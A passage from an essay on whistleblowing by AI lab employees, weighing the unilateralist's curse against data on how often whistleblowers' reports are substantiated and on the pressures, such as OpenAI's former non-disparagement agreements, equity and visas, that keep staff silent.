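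Even an employee whose estimate is right may lack the authority to act on it. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls the unauthorised disclosure of state secrets "political vigilantism", because the person crosses the boundaries around those secrets to challenge how others hold or use power. She thinks such disclosures are sometimes justifiable but need a special defence in a democracy, where obeying the law is a way of respecting collective decisions. This objection is weaker against a leak from an AI lab, since no electorate chose the managers who decided what to keep secret, but it still has some force because democratic legislatures made the laws that protect trade secrets.

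### Is the lab acting unilaterally too?

An employee accused of acting alone may reply that the lab does the same whenever it releases a risky model. The definition of the curse supports this reply. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by emitting sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, one goes ahead, and temperatures fall for everybody. Labs are in a similar position when each of them could release a model that might help people build weapons. The lab with the most optimistic estimate of the risk is likely to release first, and the public bears the consequences. The agreement of thousands of the lab's employees makes little difference if they all share the same optimism. The labs are also a skewed group, because people who thought such models too dangerous to build may never have founded a lab.

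Bostrom and colleagues also consider five countries that could each carry out such a project. Four agree to vote and accept the result, while the fifth wants a vote but will go ahead whatever the others decide. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it may be unfair to count the fifth country's vote. An employee could similarly argue that managers who would ignore every objection to a release have no right to demand deference from their staff.

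This reply has limits. The lab's recklessness does not make the employee's estimate accurate. If ten employees all think their lab is reckless, the one who most overestimates the value of leaking is still the most likely to leak. The charge may also misdescribe the lab's fault. The curse concerns honest mistakes about the common good, but a company that releases a model for profit may have put its own interests first, which is a serious but more familiar fault. A lab that has followed the law and told regulators what it knows has also deferred to others to some extent, although the absence of any relevant law shows only that nobody has decided the matter.

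The reply works best when a disclosure gives the decision to more people. If managers hide a failed test from a regulator who can delay the release, an employee who reports it ends the lab's unilateral control without deciding the outcome alone. The reply works badly for an employee who publishes a model's weights to prove that the model is dangerous, because that employee makes an irreversible release on their own authority, which is what they accuse the lab of doing.

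### The case for applying the curse

Even with these exceptions, the curse probably applies to many disclosures at AI labs. Large companies circulate memos and test results widely, so an alarming document may have dozens of readers. Fear of dismissal offsets the curse only while the group is small. With the 2% and 0.5% chances used above, at least one of ten frightened employees would disclose about 18% of the time when disclosure is warranted and about 5% of the time when it isn't. With two hundred employees, the figures are 98% and 63%.

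Among people who know the same information, those who disclose it also tend to be the ones with the highest estimates of the value of disclosing. If fifty people make unbiased estimates, the highest will on average be more than two standard deviations too high. An employee who has concluded that disclosure is clearly right would feel the same way whether they were correct or the most mistaken of the fifty, and they can't tell which from their own sincerity or careful thought.

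Disclosure is also hard to reverse, because nobody can recall a document once strangers have copied it. An employee who waits can often still disclose later, but that doesn't help if the danger is imminent, such as a release planned for tomorrow. Journalists provide less of a check than an employee might hope, because they can face the unilateralist's curse themselves. As Bostrom and colleagues note, if several news organisations hold the same material, it becomes public as soon as one of them thinks it worth publishing.

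Private information can also mislead when it is incomplete. Kumar and Santoro discuss the political theorist Rahul Sagar, who argues that people who leak state secrets rarely know the constraints that decision-makers faced or all the consequences of disclosure. In his view, people who lack this knowledge should respect the government's decision to keep the secret. Kumar and Santoro reply that his standard is too demanding because every choice under uncertainty relies on incomplete information. They think strong evidence of a crime or of a gross violation of rights can outweigh what the leaker does not know.

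They are right that nobody could meet Sagar's standard. But the curse makes incomplete information more dangerous than they acknowledge. If one team has seen an alarming test result and another has already fixed the problem, only the first will want to disclose it, so the employees most likely to act are those who lack the reassuring evidence. Before acting, an employee should work out what fact would make the alarming result harmless, and who at the lab would know it.

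### When to raise the threshold

An employee has reason to raise their action threshold when:

- Many people have read and understood the same material, and any of them could disclose it.
- Colleagues from different teams, with little to lose, have considered this particular disclosure and decided against it.
- The disagreement remains after colleagues have seen the employee's evidence.
- Nobody could undo the disclosure, and waiting would cost little.
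- Another team may know a fact that explains the problem away.
- The employee resents someone involved or would enjoy the attention.

The curse gives them little reason to raise it when:

- They are the only person, or one of very few, with the decisive evidence.
- Their colleagues would risk their pay or expose their own misconduct by speaking.
- The colleagues who disagree all rely on the same manager's opinion.
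- The recipient can check the claim in confidence before acting on it.
- Fear already makes the employee demand a much stronger case than they would if they had nothing to lose.

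## How often whistleblowers' claims turn out to be right

A high action threshold makes the most sense if people who speak up alone are often wrong. Several organisations publish outcome figures for whistleblowers' reports, usually as a *substantiation rate*, which is the share of investigated reports that the investigator finds to be supported.

These figures test only part of the unilateralist's curse, which concerns mistakes about whether a disclosure does good, because they measure how often people are wrong about the facts. They also don't include how many colleagues saw the same evidence and kept quiet, so they can't show whether one person who speaks out when fifty saw the evidence is wrong more often than a sole witness.

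### Corporate hotlines

The largest dataset comes from NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines and case-management software to employers. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation's substantiation rate was 44%, down from 46% a year earlier.

NAVEX counts a report as substantiated if the employer's investigation finds it correct or partly correct. For each organisation, it divides the number of substantiated reports by the number whose investigations reached a conclusion, leaving out those the employer closed for insufficient information. It then takes the median across organisations, so a small firm counts as much as a large one.

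A report could count as substantiated even if it is only partly correct, such as when an employee reports that managers hid a failed test and the investigator finds that the test failed but nobody hid it. Employers are also judging claims about themselves, and NAVEX has a commercial interest in showing that hotlines produce useful information.

The rate varies widely between organisations, from 28% to 62% for the middle half and from 8% to 83% for the middle four-fifths. Employees probably don't differ that much in accuracy, so a large part of the spread must come from what they report and how employers investigate it.

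How often employers substantiate a report depends heavily on its subject. In NAVEX's pooled data, they substantiated 83% of reports about imminent threats, 69% about product quality and safety, 46% about accounting, 32% about discrimination and 16% about retaliation. A manager's reason for dismissing someone is harder to prove than a fault in a product. By the same reasoning, a claim that an AI lab skipped a required test should be easier to confirm than a claim that managers skipped it out of greed. The rates for individual subjects also vary from year to year. Employers substantiated 61% of accounting reports in 2024 and 46% of product quality and safety reports in 2022.

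### Named, anonymous and second-hand reports

The median substantiation rate is 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. Anonymous reporters may be less careful because they risk less if they are wrong, but there are other explanations. Investigators often cannot question them. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up. Anonymous and named reports also tend to cover different subjects. Only 7% of reports about imminent threats are anonymous, compared with 43% of complaints about incivility, which employers substantiate much less often.

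Anonymity cannot fully explain why some reports are substantiated less often than others, because online reports are more often anonymous than telephone hotline reports (71% against 50%) yet have a higher substantiation rate (39% against 33%). Reports made in other ways, mostly in person, have the highest rate, at 60%. Since 34% of anonymous reports are substantiated, a recipient who ignored them all would miss many accurate ones.

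Kyle Welch, an accounting professor who studied NAVEX's hotline data from 2004 to 2017, writes in NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* that second-hand reports are more valuable and more credible than people used to think. One possible reason is that someone who passes on a colleague's account has less of a personal stake in it. They may also pass on only the accounts they find convincing. Welch's finding is a reason not to dismiss an AI lab employee who heard about a hidden result from the person who ran the test, though whoever investigates the claim should still ask that person.

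### What a large number of reports means

A company that receives many internal reports might have many problems, or many employees who complain about nothing. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 publicly traded US firms. Their data included how much information each report contained, how thoroughly managers reviewed it, how long the review took and how it ended. To see what heavier use of a reporting system was associated with, they compared firms whose employees sent more reports, and more detailed ones, with firms whose employees used the system less.

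Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that firms with heavier use of internal whistleblowing systems had less legal trouble. An increase in use of one standard deviation, roughly the step from an average firm to one in the top sixth, was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1% less paid in settlements. The association was stronger over three years.

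Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, compare a firm that receives many internal reports to a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table. In their view, more reports can be a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early, and not necessarily that the firm has more problems. A lack of reports doesn't necessarily mean a firm has few problems either. According to NAVEX's *Research Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, many executive teams had a stated goal of receiving no reports, which a company can achieve by not telling employees that the reporting system exists.

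The study does not measure how many reports were true. It is also observational, and the firms with more internal reports tended to be older and more profitable, so good management might explain both the reports and the shortage of lawsuits. But if most reports were groundless and costly, firms with more of them would be unlikely to have fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. The reports were also made inside companies, where managers can check a claim before anyone else hears it, so the result offers little support for going to the press.

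### From 1,000 disclosures to ten findings

The US Office of Special Counsel, which receives disclosures from federal employees, publishes enough figures to follow disclosures from arrival to outcome. Its lawyers normally decide within 45 days whether a disclosure shows a substantial likelihood of serious wrongdoing, such as a violation of law or a specific danger to public health. If so, they can refer it to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and report back. A disclosure counts as "substantiated" if the agency's investigation upheld at least part of it. As with corporate hotlines, the accused organisation investigates itself, although the Office reviews whether the agency's report is reasonable.

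In one confirmed case, employees of the Mine Safety and Health Administration revealed that the agency had listed working mines in US Pacific territories as abandoned, which let it avoid legally required inspections.

According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, the Office received 2,535 disclosures that year and referred 23 to agency heads. *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, puts the referrals at 27. Either figure is about 1% of the disclosures received. From fiscal year 2022 through 2025, the Office received 6,457 disclosures and referred 97. In the same period, agencies substantiated 153 disclosures and failed to substantiate 80, a substantiation rate of 66%.

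The agencies' findings outnumber the referrals, presumably because many of the investigations began before 2022. The table therefore uses the 66% rate to estimate how the referrals made in those four years will end.

| Stage | Out of 1,000 disclosures |
|---|---|
| The Office receives the disclosure | 1,000 |
| The Office does not refer it to an agency head | 985 |
| The Office refers it to an agency head | 15 |
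| The agency substantiates at least part of it | 10 |
| The agency does not substantiate it | 5 |

Dividing the 153 findings by the 6,457 disclosures gives 24 per 1,000 instead of ten. That figure is probably too high for recent disclosures, because some of the findings came from older ones.

Neither number means that 98% or 99% of federal whistleblowers are wrong, because no agency head made a finding on the 985 disclosures that the Office did not refer. Some are not covered by the law or contain too little evidence, and the Office may informally pass others to an agency's lawyers or its inspector general, an internal watchdog. If one in five of the 985 were accurate, there would be about 200 accurate disclosures in addition to the ten confirmed ones.

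The number of referrals may also depend on the Office's capacity. Referrals stayed between 19 and 28 a year while disclosures nearly tripled, so the share referred fell from 2.9% to 0.9%. The extra disclosures may have been weaker, or the Office, with about 123 staff for all its work, may have been unable to pursue more.

### Tips to the financial regulator

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people whose information leads to successful enforcement. In fiscal year 2025 it received about 27,000 tips and rewarded 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is fewer than two awards per 1,000 tips, but two individuals sent about 12,000 of the tips. Without those, the rate would be about three per 1,000. In fiscal year 2026 the SEC rewarded 65 people, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). With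 about 26,000 tips, that is 2.5 per 1,000.

An accurate tip can easily earn no award from the SEC. The agency pays only when a whistleblower voluntarily provides original information that it uses in a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. Tips about real but small frauds don't qualify, nor do tips about frauds that investigators had already uncovered. Awards can also come years after the tip, so most people rewarded in a given year did not submit their tips that year.

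The ratio of enforcement actions to tips does not measure how often whistleblowers are right. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* shows that tips rose from 18,000 in 2023 to 26,000 in 2026, while the SEC's enforcement actions fell from 784 to 348. Actions per 100 tips dropped from about 4.4 to 1.3, but whistleblowers probably did not become three times less accurate in three years. The SEC presents the smaller number of cases as a deliberate choice, and many of its cases do not start with a tip.

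The number of tips can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers say artificial intelligence is leading to a surge of tips. If tips become easier to write, the share that earns an award may fall even as the number of good tips grows.

### Lawsuits and retaliation complaints

Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on behalf of the US government over fraud against it and receive a share of any money recovered. The Justice Department decides whether to join the suit. It may decline because the sum is small or its lawyers are busy, so its decision is not a verdict on the claim, though people sometimes treat it as one. If it declines, the whistleblower can usually continue alone. Many of the suits it joins end in settlements in which the company often admits nothing.

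The outcomes of retaliation complaints don't show how often whistleblowers are right. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, investigates whether the employer punished a worker for raising a concern. The worker generally must have reasonably believed the concern, but it need not have been correct. An engineer can therefore win a retaliation case after reasonably but mistakenly reporting a machine as dangerous, or lose one despite being right about the machine because the employer had another reason to dismiss them.

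The Office of Special Counsel, which handles such complaints for federal employees, obtained 282 favourable outcomes in 219 cases in the 2025 fiscal year for people who alleged reprisal for whistleblowing. In one settlement, an agency paid $600,000 to a former chief financial officer who said it had dismissed them for complaining to the inspector general and Congress. The payment suggests that the retaliation claim was strong, but it does not show that the original complaints were accurate.

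### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The rates in the table below differ more in what they count than in how reliable the whistleblowers are.

| Figure | What counts as success | Out of what | Why an accurate claim can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% of hotline reports (NAVEX) | The employer confirms at least part | Reports that reached a conclusion, at the median employer | The employer investigates badly or protects itself |
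| 66% of federal disclosures (Office of Special Counsel) | The accused agency confirms at least part | Disclosures with a recorded result, after strict screening | The agency investigates badly or protects itself |
| About 0.2% of tips (SEC) | The SEC grants an award | All tips received that year | The case is small, unfinished or already known |
| 16% of retaliation reports (NAVEX) | The employer confirms retaliation | Retaliation reports that reached a conclusion | Nobody can prove the manager's motive |

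Screening alone could explain why the federal rate is higher than the hotline rate. The Office of Special Counsel refers fewer than 2% of disclosures, and these should be the best documented. If a corporate hotline investigated only its strongest 2%, its substantiation rate would probably rise too, even if employees' reports were no more accurate overall.

All these figures also cover people who reported to someone who could check their claims. Nobody publishes a comparable rate for leaks to journalists or documents posted online.

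### From a substantiation rate to a decision

An unsubstantiated report may still be true. Suppose employees make 100 reports, of which 60 are true, and investigators confirm 70% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. They will confirm 42 true reports and 2 false ones, a substantiation rate of 44%. Of the 56 reports they do not confirm, 18 are true. The rate would also be 44% if only 44 of the 100 reports were true and the investigators made no mistakes, so readers can't tell from the published rate alone how many reports were true. They also can't tell how many whistleblowers act in bad faith, because the rate doesn't separate lies from honest mistakes.

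How likely a claim must be before someone discloses it depends on the consequences of being right and wrong. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, B the net good that the disclosure does if it is true, and H the harm it does if it is false. When B and H are both positive, disclosure is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means that

p > H / (B + H)

If a false accusation in a newspaper would do three times as much harm as a true one would do good, the employee needs to be more than 75% sure the accusation is true. If a false confidential report to the board would do a fifth as much harm as a true one would do good, 17% is enough. The same evidence can therefore justify telling the board but not a newspaper.

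B can also be negative, in which case disclosure is not justified even if the claim is certain to be true. For example, a test report may prove that a lab ignored a danger but also contain instructions for causing it. Publication may also add nothing to a private correction. A whistleblower at the US Bureau of Prisons disclosed that staff were not properly recording or collecting court-ordered payments from prisoners. An audit confirmed that staff had mishandled over $2.5 million, and the Bureau introduced training and regular checks. Publishing the prisoners' payment records would have proved the same point but exposed private information and probably recovered no more money.

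### AI labs

No AI lab appears to have published a substantiation rate for its employees' reports, and the programmes above do not provide one. The Office of Special Counsel covers federal employees, the SEC sorts tips by type of violation, and NAVEX's list of its largest industries has no category for AI developers. Beri and Baker studied 30 successful cases, so their study does not give an error rate either.

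An employee who wants a starting estimate has to take one from other settings. About one half seems reasonable for a factual claim when the employee knows nothing else about it, since the hotline rate is a little below that and the rate for screened federal disclosures is above it. The details of the case should then change the estimate a lot. A named tester who has the original results deserves much more confidence than someone repeating a rumour about a meeting.

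Even a reliable rate of confirmed reports from AI labs would cover only some of what their employees worry about. An investigator can establish whether a lab ran the tests it promised, but can't confirm now that a model will cause a disaster in five years. A lab could still publish how many reports it received, investigated, confirmed and closed for lack of evidence. Outsiders could then at least see how often employees are right about claims that can be checked.

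## What keeps AI lab employees silent

A substantiation rate counts only people who reported something, so it leaves out employees who see a problem and stay silent. Employees at AI labs may have good reasons to do so. Fear of the consequences prevents some accurate disclosures as well as some mistaken ones.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms OpenAI set for departing staff. According to her report, as quoted by Willison (2024), the exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

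OpenAI pressed employees to promise silence when they left. A separation letter, which mhlakhani (2024) quotes from Vox, told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. OpenAI offered nothing for this promise beyond the units, which the employees had already earned. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024), a LessWrong post, traces the practice back to at least 2017 and adds that OpenAI also threatened to make the units unsellable. The threat was serious because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees depended on the company to let them sell.

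A confidentiality agreement would have been enough to protect OpenAI's secrets, since criticism based on public facts gives rivals or criminals nothing useful.

Because those who signed the agreement could not mention it, someone who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI might have concluded that they had few complaints. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, many of the company's current employees did not know about the agreements either. Employees cannot judge what their colleagues' silence means without knowing what those colleagues stand to lose by speaking, and the ban kept this secret.

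### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign. He had resigned by 18 April 2024 because, according to *OpenAI exodus*, he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his vested equity was worth nearly $2 million. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI insiders, says it made up 85% of his family's net worth.

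After Piper's first story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Days later, Vox published documents showing, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing such terms. His signature makes his account harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read the clause.

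According to Quartz, OpenAI then told CNBC that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also promised to release former employees from existing clauses, except where the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo lost nothing in the end, but he could not have known that when he refused.

It is unclear how many people the agreements silenced. AIWI, citing a LessWrong post, says the agreements bound over 500 former employees, of whom only five have publicly confirmed their release. The 500 figure seems to be an estimate, because outsiders could only infer from the financial pressure that most departing employees had signed.

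The second figure does not mean that about 495 people are still bound. OpenAI released people by private email, and one recipient suggested in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that others might have a reason not to announce their release. Someone still bound by the original terms could not say so. The post's title refers to "warrant canaries", statements on a company's website that it has never received a secret order for client data. If the company receives one, it deletes the statement, which warns readers without breaking the secrecy rule. Similarly, if every former employee who was free to criticise OpenAI said so, the silence of the others would suggest that they were still bound.

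### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's earlier non-disclosure agreements and check whether its reforms complied with the law. In their letter, quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024), they alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive their right to government whistleblower payments. They also wanted a fine for each improper agreement, according to Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs*.

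This charge differed from the one in May, which concerned public criticism. A contract that discourages people from going to a regulator makes their claims less likely to reach a body that can check them.

Senator Charles Grassley followed up in August with a letter to Altman, asking how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had allowed it (Grassley, 2024). An employee who has to ask the company's permission cannot report in confidence. Neither the complaint nor the letter is a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

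### What the labs' rules say in 2026

Labs do not usually publish their employment contracts, so outsiders learn about them mainly from policies and public statements. In its January 2026 *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI (2026) tells staff they may report concerns to outside authorities, including the SEC and Congress, without informing the company first, and forbids retaliation against anyone who does so in good faith. The same policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct and states that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, unless the law protects the disclosure.

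OpenAI's policy treats safety concerns separately from misconduct. For safety concerns, the compliance team consults experts and may conclude that the right people have already made the decision. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation. It also asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it in good faith and after a real debate, in which case disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. This advice resembles the principle of conformity. It is reasonable for someone who has lost an open argument, but less useful to someone who thinks the decision-makers never saw a crucial test result. OpenAI also benefits when staff follow it.

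AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company has published. It finds that OpenAI at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including a larger role for the compliance team. Transformer had reported criticism that the earlier reporting channels ran through the company's own lawyers, who would have to defend it against a complaint. AIWI still doubts that employees could enforce the policy's promise against retaliation in court, except where a law already protects them.

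Other labs have disclosed less. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, xAI and Anthropic said they had unpublished policies, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. By January 2026 Anthropic had released a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, but AIWI notes that the released policy does not cover other kinds of misconduct. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published any whistleblowing policy.

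Anthropic has used non-disparagement agreements too. McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on LessWrong that the company had never tied them to vested equity, and that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so. He added that Anthropic would keep honouring its existing agreements, such as mutual ones.

OpenAI's reversal was a promise by one company. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it did not change the law that had let OpenAI propose such contracts, so another lab could propose them. A court might refuse to enforce the terms against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even if the company would probably lose. According to The Information, several AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, have also lobbied against legislation that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that it could bring their trade secrets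 into the open.

### Shares, jobs and visas

Even without a non-disparagement agreement, employees who speak out can lose a lot of money. Those who resign or lose their jobs usually forfeit unvested equity, so waiting is most tempting just before a vesting date. A planned share sale or IPO can also tempt people with vested equity to wait, because it may be their first good chance to sell. A damaging disclosure could also lower the value of shares held by the discloser and their colleagues.

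Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, with a public warning about AI. According to Axios' *Scoop*, his equity would have vested two months later. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Giving up the money is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does not make his forecast more accurate. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Kokotajlo, by contrast, risked pay he had already earned.

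Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI told staff in December 2025 that new employees would no longer have to work for six months before any equity vested. A person who discovers a problem in their first weeks there now has less reason to wait before speaking up. Employees can also find it hard to give up their financial interest. One former OpenAI employee wrote in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the company had not let them donate their equity or give it to a colleague.

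The job market is another pressure. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as fairly tight-knit and expect whistleblowers to face serious social consequences. Yet labs compete hard for researchers. Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A well-known researcher may therefore have less to fear than an administrator or a contractor who labels data.

AIWI followed six named whistleblowers from AI and technology companies. Three later founded organisations, and one still works for the company they criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

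An employee whose visa depends on their job may have to leave the country if they lose that job. Beri and Baker suggest offering US S visas to foreign whistleblowers, mainly so that people abroad can report violations such as chip smuggling. They have no data on how often visa worries keep staff at AI labs silent.

### Investigations and loyalty

Labs also search for the sources of leaks. AIWI lists a February 2026 case in which OpenAI's security team reportedly used a version of ChatGPT to compare news stories with internal messages, emails and documents, and work out which employees had seen the leaked information. A company has good reason to look for someone who gave away trade secrets. But an employee with a legitimate concern may fear the same search, especially if they are unsure whether the law protects them.

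Dismissals can have a similar effect even when nobody can establish the reason for them. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and her objections had played no part. She denied discriminating. Her former colleagues cannot easily tell who is right, and the possibility of retaliation may discourage them from speaking up.

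In AIWI's *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, one lab insider expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another did not know the company's procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how it chose them, so these comments show that such fears exist but not how common they are.

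An anonymous survey might fill this gap. AIWI has developed one with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover concerns that staff could raise, what stops them from doing so, and which channels they know about. No results appear to be public yet. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer, and frightened people less likely, even with a promise of anonymity.

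Loyalty to the lab's mission can also keep employees silent, though its effect is harder to measure. Many employees believe the world is safer if their lab stays ahead of less careful rivals. They may decide that an accurate disclosure would do more harm than good because it would help a competitor. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Someone who stays silent for this reason may be acting unselfishly, but if the belief is mistaken and most of their colleagues share it, none of them will correct it.

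Only 2 of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study were clearly worried about harming their organisation. This finding may not apply to AI labs, where more people see the company's success as a public good. The study also left out people whose loyalty had kept them silent. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* attributes inaction to workplace culture rather than ignorance of the risks, and the researchers plan a larger survey to test this.

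### What happened to people who spoke up

Beri and Baker chose their 30 cases at random, from 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. They spent 90 to 180 minutes researching each one, using interviews, news reports and academic work. Where they could not establish a fact, they gave a range. The lower figure in the table counts only confirmed cases, and the upper figure also includes unclear ones.

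| What the whistleblower experienced | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to their career | 17–30% |
| Fear of retaliation before reporting | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Social pressure against reporting | 47–77% |

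Three of the four people known to have received death threats worked for private companies. Money encouraged at least eight of the 30, although only four reported through a process that could have paid them. Nearly all had moral reasons as well.

A dramatic dismissal can help make a case famous, so this small sample of well-known whistleblowers may overstate how often retaliation happens. It may also understate how much fear matters, because everyone in it overcame their fear.

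An older study of corporate fraud found retaliation even more often. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. These figures exclude frauds that nobody exposed, and people who stayed anonymous may have faced less retaliation.

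The same study found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. The US government is often the victim of healthcare fraud, so whistleblowers can earn a reward under the False Claims Act. This suggests that employees respond to what they personally stand to gain or lose by reporting, although fraud may also be easier to notice in healthcare.

### Adding a personal cost to the formula

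The model of the unilateralist's curse can include these pressures. The calculation below extends the one by Bostrom and colleagues and does not appear in their paper. Suppose that disclosing costs an employee c, measured in the same units as V, the disclosure's value to everyone. The employee then discloses only if their estimate of V is greater than c. With N people who each face this cost, the chance that at least one discloses is

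P = 1 − F(c − V*)^N

V*, F and the normally distributed errors are the same as in the original model.

With five people and c = 2, a harmful disclosure (V* = −1) happens only if someone overestimates its value by more than 3. The chance of this is 0.7%, compared with 58% when c = 0. But a useful disclosure (V* = +1) still requires someone to overestimate its value by more than 1, so 42% of the time nobody discloses.

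| People who could disclose | Personal cost c | A harmful disclosure (V* = −1) happens | A useful disclosure (V* = +1) does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 1 | 11% | 3% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.02% | 89% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1% | 84% |
| 50 | 2 | 7% | 0.02% |

Some fear can therefore be useful in a group. With five people, a penalty of 1 prevents most of the harmful disclosures and few of the useful ones. A penalty of 2 prevents far too many disclosures if five people have seen the evidence, but does little damage if fifty have. It does the most damage when there is only one witness, because the unilateralist's curse does not apply and nobody else can make the disclosure.

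Fear is still a crude way to prevent mistakes, because someone with an accurate claim may have as much to lose as someone with a false one. Halving everyone's errors would prevent as many harmful disclosures as a cost of 1 does, but someone would almost certainly still make the useful one. Giving employees access to the missing facts is therefore better than frightening them.

People also differ in how much they have to lose. If four of the five would lose 2 by speaking and the fifth would lose nothing, a harmful disclosure happens about 16% of the time, and a useful one fails to happen about 8% of the time. The person who speaks may be the one with savings or another job offer rather than the one with the best evidence.

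Nobody can convert $2 million or a lost visa into these units, so the figures do not describe any actual lab. But employees can ask themselves whether they would disclose if someone guaranteed their income and career. If they would, they are staying silent to protect themselves, and the curse gives them little reason to raise their threshold for acting any further. They may still decide that the sacrifice is too much to ask of them.

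### Is there too much silence?

A small number of disclosures could mean that employees are too afraid to speak or that they have little to disclose. Better evidence would come from cases where speaking became less risky for them. If a lab removed a threat to employees' equity and they then made many new reports, independent investigators could check those reports. The earlier silence would look excessive if most of the reports were accurate, important and new to the people able to act, and less harmful if most were mistaken, trivial or already known to those people.

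Investigations after accidents could also help. If they repeatedly found that employees had known about a danger and kept quiet to protect their jobs, that would show that fear does serious damage. If the employees who knew had already reported the danger through an effective channel, or if nobody had known, fear would not be the problem. Researchers could also use an anonymous survey to ask staff why they had not disclosed a concern. "I thought publication would do harm" would suggest a judgment about V, while "I would have lost my shares" would suggest that c mattered.

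Fear has not silenced everyone. AIWI found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and technology companies raised concerns anonymously through journalists, but nobody knows how many others stayed quiet.

OpenAI's reversal in 2024 was only a partial test, because the company lifted its ban on criticism but left its confidentiality agreements in place. Within weeks, current and former employees published the open letter calling for a right to warn, but it described no specific incident. The signers may have had no hidden scandal to reveal, or the confidentiality agreements could have stopped them from describing one.

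## Why institutions protect people who act against their employer

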